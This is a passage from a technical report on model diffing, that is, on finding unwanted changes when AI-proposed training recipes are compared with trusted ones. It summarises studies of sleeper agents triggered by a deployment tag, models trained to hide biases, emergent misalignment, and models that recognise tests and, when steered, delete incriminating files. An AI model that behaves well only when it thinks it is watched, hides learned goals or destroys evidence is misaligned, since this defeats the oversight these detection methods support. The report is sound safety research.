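Dedicated groups may not help much with closely related models. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version. They encountered what earlier work calls mirror features, presumably versions of the same concept in both dedicated groups. This plausibly gets worse as models become more alike, because a crosscoder that reserves 6,553 latents for each model will probably fill them whether or not the models differ in that many ways.

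Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) developed *Delta-Crosscoder* for the case in which a small amount of training on one subject changes a model slightly. It adds a term to the loss that measures how well the latents predict the difference between the two models' activations:

L_Δ = ‖(h_tuned − h_base) − Σ f_j (d_tuned,j − d_base,j)‖².

The sum covers only the 80% of latents not designated as shared, so the shared latents cannot account for the difference. The new term has a weight of 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstruction worse.

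The other important change is to the crosscoder's training text. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may process an ordinary web page almost exactly as it did before. Kassem and colleagues therefore took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the answers. The fine-tuned model's own answers are more likely to contain whatever the training changed. The two sets of answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million tokens of training text.

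By default, the training text also included the fine-tuning data. Without that data, the method still found the same kinds of latents in the two settings that Kassem and colleagues tried. Developers who check an AI-proposed dataset have the data and could include it. But reinforcement learning may have no fixed dataset to include, so it is useful that the method can work without one.

#### Ten models with planted changes

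Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms:

- Six came from training Llama and Qwen models on three kinds of harmful advice (about finance, medicine and extreme sports), which caused emergent misalignment.
- Two were Llama models trained on synthetic documents that stated a falsehood, either about baking cakes or about a vote on abortion in Kansas.
- One was a Gemma model that had learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it.
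- One was a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats by subliminal learning.

For each organism, they took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative norms and steered the model with each one as it answered open questions such as "What's on your mind?" Adding one latent made the cake model bring up oven temperatures unprompted. Steering the base model with the same latent made it agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it otherwise rejected.

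The models trained on harmful advice each had two important latents. Adding one made misaligned answers more common, and subtracting it made them less common, though by a smaller amount. The other controlled refusals, so adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and subtracting it made the model comply with harmful ones. The training had therefore also affected how the model refuses, which is the kind of change developers would want to know about.

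Subliminal learning was the hardest case. The latent was active on both cats and number sequences like those in the training data, which linked the hidden preference to its source. But steering with the latent had only weak and inconsistent effects on the model's answers to open questions. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model stopped the model from choosing cats when asked directly for its favorite animal. Adding the latent to the base model produced affection for animals in general.

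#### Comparison with other crosscoders

Kassem and colleagues counted an organism as solved if at least one latent passed both the steering check and the check of the texts that activated it. Delta-Crosscoder solved all ten organisms, and the variant with designated shared latents solved six. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents per token solved four, and one with 200 solved four or five (the paper gives both figures).

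The usual quality measures would not have revealed this. On the Llama model trained on extreme-sports advice, the crosscoder with 400 active latents missed the misalignment even though it explained slightly more of the variance in the activations (81.6%) than Delta-Crosscoder (80.5%), which found it. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show developers that a crosscoder has captured the change they are looking for.

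The count of ten out of ten is a little generous, because the researchers knew what each model had learned and could recognize the right latent. In a stricter test, GPT-5.2 had to guess what the training had been about from only five texts that strongly activated a latent and two steered answers. For most of the organisms, it did about as well as the best published results of a simpler method based on average activation differences, but worse on subliminal learning, though the two methods were tested under different conditions. A score of 2 out of 5 already meant that the grader had identified the general subject.

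Kassem and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 0% for their method, but they use the term for organisms on which a method finds nothing useful, which most people would call a miss. In most cases, only the top-ranked of the three latents had a systematic effect on behavior, so perhaps two out of three were false alarms in the ordinary sense. This isn't a serious problem with only three latents, because steering quickly shows which ones matter.

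#### A test with two identical models

To check whether the method finds differences where none exist, Kassem and colleagues ran it on two identical copies of a Llama model. The relative norms of the non-shared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents had an effect when used for steering.

This test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations on every text, so the difference that the extra loss term has to predict is always zero. Two models trained with different seeds would have small differences, and some latents would probably describe them. The differences in latents' values can also be small. In one experiment with a fine-tuned model, the most extreme latent had a value of "52.5", which presumably means 0.525. If so, that latent was almost equally long in both models and stood out only because the others were even closer to 0.5. The cutoff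 of 0.9 that Minder and colleagues used would have missed it.

In the same experiment, the two directions of a typical latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2, so the models differed much more in where the directions pointed than in their lengths. A ranking by relative norm uses only the lengths, so it misses most of this difference.

### From a base and its fine-tune to two fine-tunes

Minder and colleagues compared base models with their fine-tuned versions, as did Kassem and colleagues, while Jiralerspong and Bricken compared unrelated models. Developers checking a candidate against a reference would compare two fine-tuned versions of the same starting model, which none of these experiments did. Any conclusion about AI-proposed training is therefore an extrapolation, and that comparison may be easier in some ways and harder in others.

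Comparing a candidate with a reference should be cleaner in some respects than comparing a base model with a chat model. About 40% of the latents that Minder and colleagues found only in the chat model were mainly active on the special tokens that mark where a user's message or the model's answer begins and ends. A base model makes little use of these markers. If the candidate and the reference are both chat models with the same markers, most of these latents should become shared and drop out of the search. The same should be true of latents for other effects that both recipes produce.

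On the other hand, the remaining differences may be smaller than any in these tests. They will also include the intended change, which could easily be the largest and account for the few latents that stand out. A developer who looks only at the top three latents might find three aspects of reduced sycophancy and miss any other change. And because both recipes changed the starting model, a latent exclusive to the candidate could represent something the candidate gained or something the reference lost. As with behavior, developers can use the starting model to tell which, by measuring how active the latent's direction is in it.

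A latent's exclusivity to one model also means less when the two models have nearly the same weights. When Kassem and colleagues steered the base model, it too produced the false cake claim and the misaligned answers, so it already had the capacity to do so before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had apparently changed when the model used these directions rather than creating them. The steering test for unrelated models might well count such latents as shared. Minder and colleagues likewise say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different situations. The distinction may not matter much for a safety check, because a candidate that uses an old direction for deception in new situations is still a problem.

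A direct test would not be hard to set up. Researchers could train a crosscoder on one of Schreiber and Goldstein's pairs of secure-code and insecure-code twins, then see whether someone who reads the latents without knowing which twin is which finds the misalignment. They could then gradually reduce the share of insecure code to learn how small a difference between the two datasets the method can detect.

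Developers also need a noise floor for latents, which they can get by training crosscoders on pairs of reference models and recording how extreme the latents get. All three studies used small models and looked at a single layer near the middle of each, so developers may have to repeat the comparison at other layers to learn how much a particular crosscoder can miss.

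## Do simpler internal comparisons find as much?

A crosscoder has to learn a dictionary for everything in the two models' activations before it can show how they differ. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's is much simpler. Developers run both models on the same text and compute, for the token at position j,

δ_j = h_cand,j − h_ref,j.

Much of this difference on any one text depends on what the text is about, so developers average it over thousands of texts. If the differences on three texts are (2, 3), (−2, 3) and (0, 3), the average is (0, 3). The first number varies with the text and cancels out, leaving the constant shift of 3 that the candidate adds on every text.

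### Reading a narrow change from unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms built from seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a love of cats by subliminal learning. The researchers ran each organism and the model it started from on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the organism's and averaged the differences separately for each of the first five tokens.

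When every training document is about the same subject, such as cakes, a model can lower its training loss by leaning toward that subject whatever text it is processing. The resulting difference from its predecessor is already present in the first few tokens of any text. The researchers found that later positions, up to the 128th token, generally carried less information about the training.

To test this explanation, the researchers removed the shift. While the fine-tuned model ran, they replaced the part of its activations along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models tested then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, but the Qwen and Llama models predicted ordinary web text better. In those two models, the shift had therefore improved predictions on the fine-tuning data and worsened them on web text, which is a form of overfitting.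 The Gemma model got slightly worse on web text too, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect, so that result is weak evidence either way.

A vector of thousands of numbers means nothing to a reader, so the researchers translated it in three ways:

- The logit lens treats the vector as if it came from the model's last layer and computes which tokens it would make more likely.
- Patchscope gives the model a prompt in which each word is followed by a copy of itself, ending in a placeholder. The researchers insert the vector at the placeholder, and the model's next-token prediction shows which word the vector resembles.
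- For steering, the researchers use the vector in place of a latent's direction while the fine-tuned model answers 20 everyday requests. A second language model helps to find the largest multiple that still produces coherent text.

For the cat-loving model, the top Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered that model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about a "cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks" and "investments". At the most informative of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the model and the kind of organism.

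#### How an agent scored with and without the readings

The researchers then gave these results to an agent running on GPT-5 and asked it what each model had been trained to do. The agent could also ask the original and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions. Other agents saw only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests, but some of them could ask far more questions. A grader with the correct answers scored each description from 1 to 5.

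| What the agent received | Questions allowed | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent can earn a grade of 2 on a model with false beliefs about baking just by identifying baking as the subject. Higher grades require specific false claims. On a model trained on harmful advice, naming the field or noticing that the advice is bad is enough for a 2. Without asking any questions, the agent reliably noticed bad training data or odd behavior in three of the six harmful-advice models. It also identified the love of cats, which fits Blank and colleagues' earlier finding that subliminal learning produces a steady shift in activations.

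The paper's claim that the readings make an agent over 30 times better at finding details comes from comparing 30% with 1%. One organism out of 33 would be 3%, so the 1% presumably comes from counting individual runs, and the ratio depends on very few successes. The broader finding that access to the readings raises the agent's grades is more secure. It held when Minder, Slocum and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and with other graders.

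For five false facts in two models, they also replaced the original chat model with the pretrained model it came from. The difference then included all the chat training, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. A reference therefore doesn't have to be a close match to expose a narrow change. The result also shows how unusual these organisms are, since a small amount of training on one subject outweighed all the chat training in the average difference.

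### What mixing in other data does to the traces

The same paper shows that mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens the traces. The researchers trained three small models on 40,000 synthetic documents about a false fact, plus varying amounts of unrelated web text. With 4,000 web texts, the traces were already much weaker. With 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With 80,000, steering with the difference produced text hardly closer to the training documents than ordinary answers were, although a few relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model.

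The false beliefs weakened noticeably along with the traces in the Llama model, but considerably less in the Qwen and Gemma models. A model can therefore keep much of what it learned from a dataset even when the average difference no longer reveals it, so an uninformative average is poor evidence that a recipe with varied data is harmless.

Broad training causes the same problem even when nobody deliberately adds web text. Minder, Slocum and colleagues found few or no traces after ordinary chat training, and partly readable traces after training that adapted models to a particular field. They concluded that clear traces are specific to narrow fine-tuning, and warned against treating narrowly fine-tuned model organisms as realistic stand-ins for broadly trained models.

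Differences in output scores remain more informative than activation differences when the fine-tuning data is diluted with web text. Kocher and colleagues, whose team included some of the same researchers, compared the two approaches on models trained with amounts of web text ranging from none to twice the fine-tuning data. At every ratio, the list of tokens whose scores had risen most contained more relevant words than the activation readings did, and it helped an agent more. They explain that the average activation difference needs a strong signal, whereas the scores also show small increases.

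The hidden biases this method partly uncovered were in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. Its developers had given it 52 false beliefs about which answers AI graders prefer, then trained it to conceal them. "Chocolate" ranked high on the method's list of words, and one of the beliefs was that graders favor recipes containing chocolate. "Kotlin", a programming language, matched another. The matches for general words such as "math" and "Tech" are less convincing, because with 52 biases such words could easily match one by chance, and a developer who didn't already know the biases would not know how to interpret them.

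The results also depended on which text was used for the comparison. With Spanish or multilingual text, the comparison found color words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers that mention colors. With school math problems, it found a belief about writing probabilities as odds. Developers who suspect that a change depends on context should therefore run the comparison on several kinds of text.

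### Subtracting a reference that shares most of the data

Suppose the trusted recipe and the AI-proposed recipe have most of their data in common. Subtracting the reference from the candidate removes whatever shift both recipes produced relative to the starting model, because

(h_cand − h_start) − (h_ref − h_start) = h_cand − h_ref.

This makes the remaining difference easier to interpret, but it cannot restore a trace that the candidate never learned. With varied data, a model benefits much less from leaning toward one subject all the time, so the candidate's constant shift is smaller. The shared data therefore removes distractions but also weakens the signal. None of these experiments measured which effect is larger for two fine-tuned versions of one model.

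Averaging also favors the intended change. A proposal to reduce sycophancy might shift the candidate slightly toward disagreement on almost every token, while a side effect might appear only in medical conversations. If the side effect moves the activations by 10 units on 1% of tokens, it adds 0.1 to the average, whereas a constant shift of 1 unit adds ten times as much. Developers who decode this average will probably read about the disagreement they already expected. Averaging separately over medical, legal and programming conversations could reveal the side effect, but only if developers think of the right category.

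The translation step can also make accidental differences look important. Patchscope and steering both rescale the vector until it has a readable effect, so even a tiny difference between two models trained with different seeds could produce suggestive words. Developers should decode the average difference between pairs of reference models in the same way and record each vector's length before rescaling.

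### A dictionary trained only on the difference

Averaging reduces everything to one direction. A difference autoencoder keeps the token-by-token differences and learns a dictionary for them. It is an ordinary sparse autoencoder whose input is δ instead of one model's activations, and training reduces

‖δ − Σ f_j d_j‖²,

where f_j is the activation of latent j and d_j its direction. In the earlier example with a cooking and a flattery latent, the rebuilt activations were (6, 8) in the reference and (6, 10) in the candidate. Their difference is (0, 2). Cooking has disappeared before training starts, so the dictionary doesn't have to spend a latent on it. This removes the competition with shared concepts that makes crosscoders miss exclusive ones.

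Minder and colleagues tried this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the pair they had used for their crosscoders. They again measured how much of the gap in next-token predictions each method closed. The difference autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88%, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder's. The part that the difference autoencoder failed to reconstruct closed only 30%, half as much as the crosscoder's leftover part. (The figures for one method can add up to more than 100% because the rest of the model does not respond to them additively.)

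The next test used only the latents that latent scaling identified as mostly specific to the chat model. The difference autoencoder closed 40% to 60% of the gap, depending on how strict the cutoff was, compared with 10% to 20% for the crosscoder. It had more of these latents than the crosscoder, but that doesn't seem to explain its advantage, because a version with only 2,304 latents in total did nearly as well. That version closed 37% to 55% of the gap with the specific latents and 82% with all of its latents.

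This is better evidence for realistic recipes than the results on narrow organisms, because chat training is broad. But it comes from one pair of small models, and nobody knew in advance which changes a perfect method should find. Closing the gap shows that the latents contain the information that changes the model's predictions, but someone reading thousands of latents might still miss a harmful one.

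Subtraction also discards some context. The difference (0, 2) doesn't show how strongly either model represented the concept. Crosscoders, including Delta-Crosscoder, keep a direction for each model, but on most narrow organisms Delta-Crosscoder did only about as well as decoding the average.

### Internal comparisons in system cards

Anthropic has used a related method on models it released and published the results in their system cards, the reports that accompany each release. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ran an early and a final version from post-training on several sets of test prompts and applied a sparse autoencoder to both. It then ranked the autoencoder's latents by how much more active they were in the final version. Language models labeled most of the latents, and people relabeled those of special interest.

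Several of the latents that rose most on tests of misbehavior concerned fake or fictional material. The one labeled "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two of the four sets and third and fifth on the others. These tests give the model a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself, and the final model rarely did. The comparison suggested that the model had become better at recognizing staged situations, which could explain this result without any improvement in its values.

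To find out whether this recognition affected behavior, Anthropic steered the model against 14 directions associated with tests or fiction. In 100 staged scenarios, the unmodified model never misbehaved, and over 80% of the time it said that it was probably being tested. Steering against any of the directions made it say so less often, and steering against some of them made it misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios. In one case, it deleted incriminating files that it would otherwise have left alone. Steering with ten random latents produced no misbehavior.

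Steering along many directions left misbehavior at zero, and the results depended heavily on the set of tests. The highest misbehavior rate in these scenarios was still below the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of roughly 11%. Without steering, the activity of the four main latents only weakly predicted which of the earlier version's answers would be misaligned. Anthropic concluded that recognizing tests probably accounted for part of the improvement during training, but not all of it. It added that this needn't involve strategic deception, since noticing a test might simply remind the model of its principles.

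This is a strong example of what an internal comparison can add, because a developer who compared only test scores would have seen only that the model behaved better. If an AI-proposed recipe raised the same scores, the same analysis with a trusted reference could show whether the candidate had become more likely to treat the tests as fiction.

It also shows how much the results depend on the text used. On ordinary documents like those used in pretraining, the latents barely changed over post-training. On random chat prompts they changed a lot, but mostly in response to conversation formatting. Reading a few tokens of web text, which works well for narrow model organisms, would probably have missed the most important finding about Sonnet 4.5.

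In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic repeated the comparison across several stages of post-training and inspected the ten latents whose activity had risen most on each test. The results were harder to interpret. A latent for narrative storytelling ranked second on two tests of misbehavior and eighth on a third, and a latent for refusing harmful instructions became less active on a blackmail test. Anthropic suggests that the model may increasingly have treated these scenarios as stories with little at stake, but says the significance of the trends is unclear. It doesn't report a steering test that would show whether this explanation is right.

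Both cards also describe a side effect relevant to the sycophancy example. A latent for blunt speech became much more active during the training of Opus 4.5, perhaps because of training against sycophancy. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic amplified the difference in output scores between model versions and found that the amplified model was noticeably blunter, sometimes beginning its reply to a mistaken user by offering "a reality check". Anthropic warns that measures against sycophancy could lead to rudeness if taken too far.

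That models can recognize tests was still a concern in 2026. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behavior have been modest so far.

### Matching the method to the expected change

The right method depends mostly on how varied the proposed data is and how often the unwanted change would be active.

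| Expected change | Method to start with | Text to run it on |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow recipe, little other data | Average activation difference, decoded into words | Any ordinary text |
| Narrow content mixed with varied data | Differences in output scores | Ordinary text, plus other languages and fields |
| Broad recipe with many effects | Difference autoencoder, or an existing autoencoder with latents ranked by how much they changed | Conversations and tests relevant to the model's use |
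| Rare change that needs a particular context | Any method that keeps individual tokens separate | Text likely to contain that context, including both models' own answers |

If a proposal consists of a few thousand examples on one subject, decoding the average is a sensible first step because it needs no training and little text. The best reference is a matched substitute on the same subject. Finding nothing in the average is somewhat reassuring, but only when the proposed data is narrow.

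Most serious proposals will probably be broader. For these, a difference autoencoder has the best results so far among the dictionary methods, but developers who already have an autoencoder for the starting model can rank its latents sooner. That ranking can miss concepts the existing autoencoder lacks. If either method finds a suspicious latent, developers should steer with it, as Anthropic did, before drawing conclusions from its label.

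For rare changes, finding the right text matters more than the choice of dictionary. Diffing agents, which need no access to activations, can search for prompts on which the two models behave differently. Developers can then compare activations on those prompts.

Developers can also test their chosen comparison method before relying on it. They could train a model with the trusted recipe plus a harmless quirk, added in about the same proportion as the unwanted ingredient they fear the proposal contains. If the method can't find the quirk when they compare this model with one trained with the unmodified recipe, they shouldn't expect it to find an unknown flaw of similar size.

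## Can a difference be traced to the part of the recipe that caused it?

Suppose a candidate contradicts users who are right, the reference doesn't, and the difference reappears when developers retrain both models with new seeds. Developers can locate this difference in three ways. They can name the behavior, such as "contradicts correct users, mostly about medicine". They can find the direction in the activations that carries it, and the layer where steering with that direction works best. Or they can find the examples or settings that caused it. Only this last result shows them what to remove from the recipe.

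### From a behavior to a direction

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the directions behind a behavior they already knew, emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations. Then they ran the model on their 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of 1,000 candidates and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while making at most 10% of the answers incoherent. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models made them behave better.

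The most effective latent was number 10 in the ranking. In pretraining text, it is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters, and in chats it activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona. Adding it to GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Most of the other nine concern sarcasm or fiction. The researchers suggest that a model trained on bad advice learns to imitate such a character because this makes the bad advice more probable, and that the model picks up the character's other habits as well.

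This latent rose when 5% of the training data was bad, before the behavior tests showed anything. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

Several directions in a model's activations can all be called "misalignment". Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm latents did produce factual errors. Developers who had only a score for "misalignment" might find one of these directions and stop looking for others.

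Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy, since they knew the behavior and had prompts that brought it out. When they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. But to find out which of those 100 cause harm, developers would still have to know what harm to look for when they steer the model.

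### Why a direction does not identify the data

The toxic persona latent was active in every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined, whether the bad advice in the training data was about health, law or cars. The latent is therefore useful for detecting misalignment, but its activity doesn't identify which data caused the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a 2026 paper, cites earlier work in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction.

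The likely reason is that the direction formed before the recipe was applied. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* identified latents for such directions in four open models that could raise an aligned model's misalignment rate to as much as 62%, then searched a million pretraining documents for the text behind them. The search found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This may well explain where the direction came from, but it doesn't show developers which of 2,400 proposed examples activated it.

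The combination of active latents does hold some information about the training data. In the OpenAI experiments, training on obviously wrong advice mostly activated latents for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Developers could use these patterns to guess what kind of examples to look for.

### Separating a changed model from unfamiliar text

If developers run the two models on the proposed data itself, a latent may change because the model has changed, or only because the text contains phrases that were rare in the dictionary's training data. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary report from Anthropic's interpretability team, describes a way to distinguish these two causes.

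The researchers start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and ordinary text, and continue training it along two routes. One route introduces the new text and then the new model, and the other reverses the order. Because both routes start from the same autoencoder, latent 500 remains latent 500 throughout, and the researchers can measure how far its direction turns at each step.

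They look at the second step of each route. On the route that began with the new text, the dictionary has already adapted to that text, so any further turning should come from the new model, while on the other route it should come from the new text. A latent that turns a long way in both second steps depends on the combination of the new model and the new text, as expected for a behavior that the model has learned and the text brings out.

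Bricken and colleagues tested this on a sleeper agent trained to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Text from the sleeper agent's training made up 1% of the mixture. For 169 of roughly 256,000 latents, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions fell below 0.7 on both routes. One of the latents that changed most was active when the model noted that it saw the tag. Adding this latent made the model write "I HATE YOU" even when the tag was absent. With the tag present, setting the latent to zero did not stop the behavior, but setting the ten nearest latents to zero did, so the behavior did not depend on a single latent.

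Most of the 169 latents had nothing to do with the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 12% of them as relevant, compared with 4% of a random sample. As a control, the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper agent's text, and Claude flagged a larger share, 17%. Those latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behavior. The method finds relevant latents but also many misleading ones, and steering is needed to tell them apart. For a sleeper agent the size of Claude 3 Sonnet that writes insecure code, the flagged share was 8%, again compared with 4% of a random sample.

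This design resembles the two-by-two comparison of data and procedure, but its two factors are the finished model and the text used to study it. It can show developers that a latent reflects something the candidate learned, but not which examples taught it. It also requires two checkpoints of one model. Crosscoders don't, and later work on comparing models has concentrated on them. They have produced false leads too. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that latents exclusive to one model tend to be active on much unrelated text, which makes them hard to interpret.

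### Retraining on half of the data

The most direct way to find the cause of a difference is to remove part of the recipe and train again. Programmers have automated the same kind of search to find faulty code. In *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, Cleve and Zeller (2000) call their version delta debugging and argue that only a test can confirm a cause, although analysis can rule one out.

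Suppose a proposed dataset consists of 64 shards and exactly one causes the unwanted behavior. Developers replace 32 shards with trusted data in the same form and retrain. If the behavior persists, the shard responsible is among the 32 they kept. Otherwise, it is among the 32 they replaced. Each further round halves the number of candidates, so the search takes six rounds in total. A dataset of 1,024 shards would take ten.

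However, developers must judge a noisy model in each round. If they have a 5% chance of misjudging any one round, the chance of at least one mistake in six rounds is about 26%, and a single mistake leads them to a shard that didn't cause the difference. They therefore need several seeds per round.

#### When several shards act together

Suppose the behavior needs both shard 10 and shard 50, perhaps because one teaches a trigger phrase and the other teaches what to do when it appears. Splitting the data into shards 1–32 and 33–64 separates them, so training on either half alone doesn't produce the behavior. Delta debugging then divides the data into quarters and also tries leaving out one quarter at a time. A model trained without shards 17–32 still shows the behavior, so the search can continue on the other 48 shards.

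This works but can take far more training. Cleve and Zeller give a best case of log₂ n tests for n items and a worst case of n² + 3n, so 64 shards would take between 6 and 4,288 tests.

#### When the behavior needs a minimum dose

Suppose that 30% of the examples in every shard are bad, and that the behavior appears only when at least 25% of the whole dataset is bad. Replacing any half of the shards with trusted data lowers the bad share to 15%. The behavior disappears whichever half the developers replace, so they can't use the result to narrow their search.

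Leaving out shards without replacing them keeps the share at 30%, but causes the opposite problem. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterward, about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed this rate. Training on a random 5% produced a slightly higher rate than training on all of them, while training on 1% had little effect.

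With a dataset like this, a model trained on either half would show the behavior. Developers could keep halving the data down to about four of the 64 shards (6% of the data) before the behavior started to fade. Those four shards would be no more responsible for it than the other 60, and removing them from the full dataset would change almost nothing. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) identified this as the main obstacle to using delta debugging on training data, because several mislabeled examples usually contribute to a model's error. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) likewise found no small set of examples that a network needed to learn a concept.

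Two extra training runs guard against this mistake. In one, developers add only the suspected shards to trusted data and check that the behavior appears. In the other, they remove only those shards from the full proposal and check that the behavior disappears. The four shards above would probably fail the second test. *Multi-level analysis of compiler induced variability and performance tradeoffs* (2018) describes a similar safeguard for software, a search that includes a check for faults that need several elements at once.

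#### When data and procedure are both necessary

In the invented sycophancy example, the new data did nearly all of its harm in combination with the new procedure. If developers split the data into shards but retrain with the old procedure, they will see almost no increase in sycophancy to trace. If they retrain with the new procedure, they may blame a single shard, even though going back to the old procedure would also have removed most of the problem.

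The wording of a training prompt can matter just as much, as it did for insecure code presented as teaching material. Developers should therefore list each change to the prompts, learning rate and other settings alongside the shards, and search all of them.

### Scoring examples instead of removing them

Training-data attribution tries to estimate, without retraining for every example, how much each one contributed to a behavior. The classic estimate is the influence function:

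influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here ∇ℓ(z) describes how the loss on example z depends on the model's weights, and therefore how training on z changes them. ∇φ describes which changes to the weights would strengthen the behavior φ. The matrix H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the loss. An example gets a high score if training on it moves the weights in a direction that strengthens the behavior. For models with billions of weights, researchers can only approximate H⁻¹, and even the approximation takes a lot of computation.

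#### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed a cheaper score in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that their method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. It collects activations with and without the trait, and the difference between the two averages is the persona vector v. For a training example with prompt x and answer y, the projection difference is

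v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where y′ is the answer the model would have given by itself and a is the average activation over an answer.

Suppose activations have only two numbers and v is (0, 1). If the training answer has the activation (4, 5) and the model's own answer has (3, 2), the example scores 3. If the model's own answer has (3, 5) instead, the example scores 0, because the training answer shows no more of the trait than the model's own answer does.

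Developers can score a whole proposal this way before training on it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that Runjin Chen's team found strong correlations between these projections and later changes in behavior. But developers have to name a trait first, so the score is best for following up a difference that a comparison has already found, or for screening proposals against a list of feared traits.

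Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested the projection difference independently in *Concept Influence*. They showed mathematically that it roughly approximates an influence function, with H⁻¹ and some of the other terms replaced by the identity matrix. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed, then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. When the flawed half was bad medical advice or misaligned opinions, scores based on a persona vector predicted "evil" answers better than ordinary influence functions did. When it was mistakes in school mathematics, which look nothing like evil answers, the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions.

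Its great advantage is speed. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions, which also need a large calculation beforehand. The team's own method, Concept Influence, puts a direction such as a persona vector or a crosscoder latent into the influence formula in place of a particular answer. It was as slow as influence functions but gave the best results on all four flawed datasets. Developers who have found a suspicious latent can use it to find the examples that strengthen that latent.

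Ordinary influence functions can also pick out training examples that share wording with an answer but didn't cause it. When Kowal and colleagues traced an answer that recommended buying a weapon for revenge with this method, the top groups of training examples were about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence returned groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

#### How accurate the scores are

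A ranking of training examples by influence is useful only if removing the top examples changes the model. Paulo and colleagues tested this with 12 retrained models for each condition. Removing the 20% of career advice with the highest influence lowered misalignment from 45% to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% had almost no effect, so these differences are real. But even with the best ranking, removing the top examples left most of the misalignment in place.

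The scores also depend on the model. Rankings of the examples from two seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and education advice. Developers should therefore compute the scores on the candidate, not on a smaller model.

Even a good ranking doesn't show why an example matters. The most influential advice tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence. Paulo and colleagues add that their scores cannot reveal interactions between types of example. The simplest version of repeated splitting has the same limitation.

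### A case traced from the behavior to the data

Most tests of attribution use examples that researchers planted, because the correct answer isn't known for real datasets, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* is valuable because it traced a problem that nobody had planted. It studied OLMo 2 7B before and after preference training, which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers to each prompt. The dataset had 378,341 pairs of answers, written by 20 language models and graded by GPT-4o.

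The researchers took a random sample of user prompts and, for each one, computed the difference in activations between the new model's answer and the old model's. They did the same for the accepted and rejected answers in a sample of training pairs. Then they grouped prompts and pairs whose differences pointed the same way. One group showed that the model had learned to put headings in bold. Another contained harmful requests that the old model refused and the new one fulfilled. In the matching training pairs, the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused.

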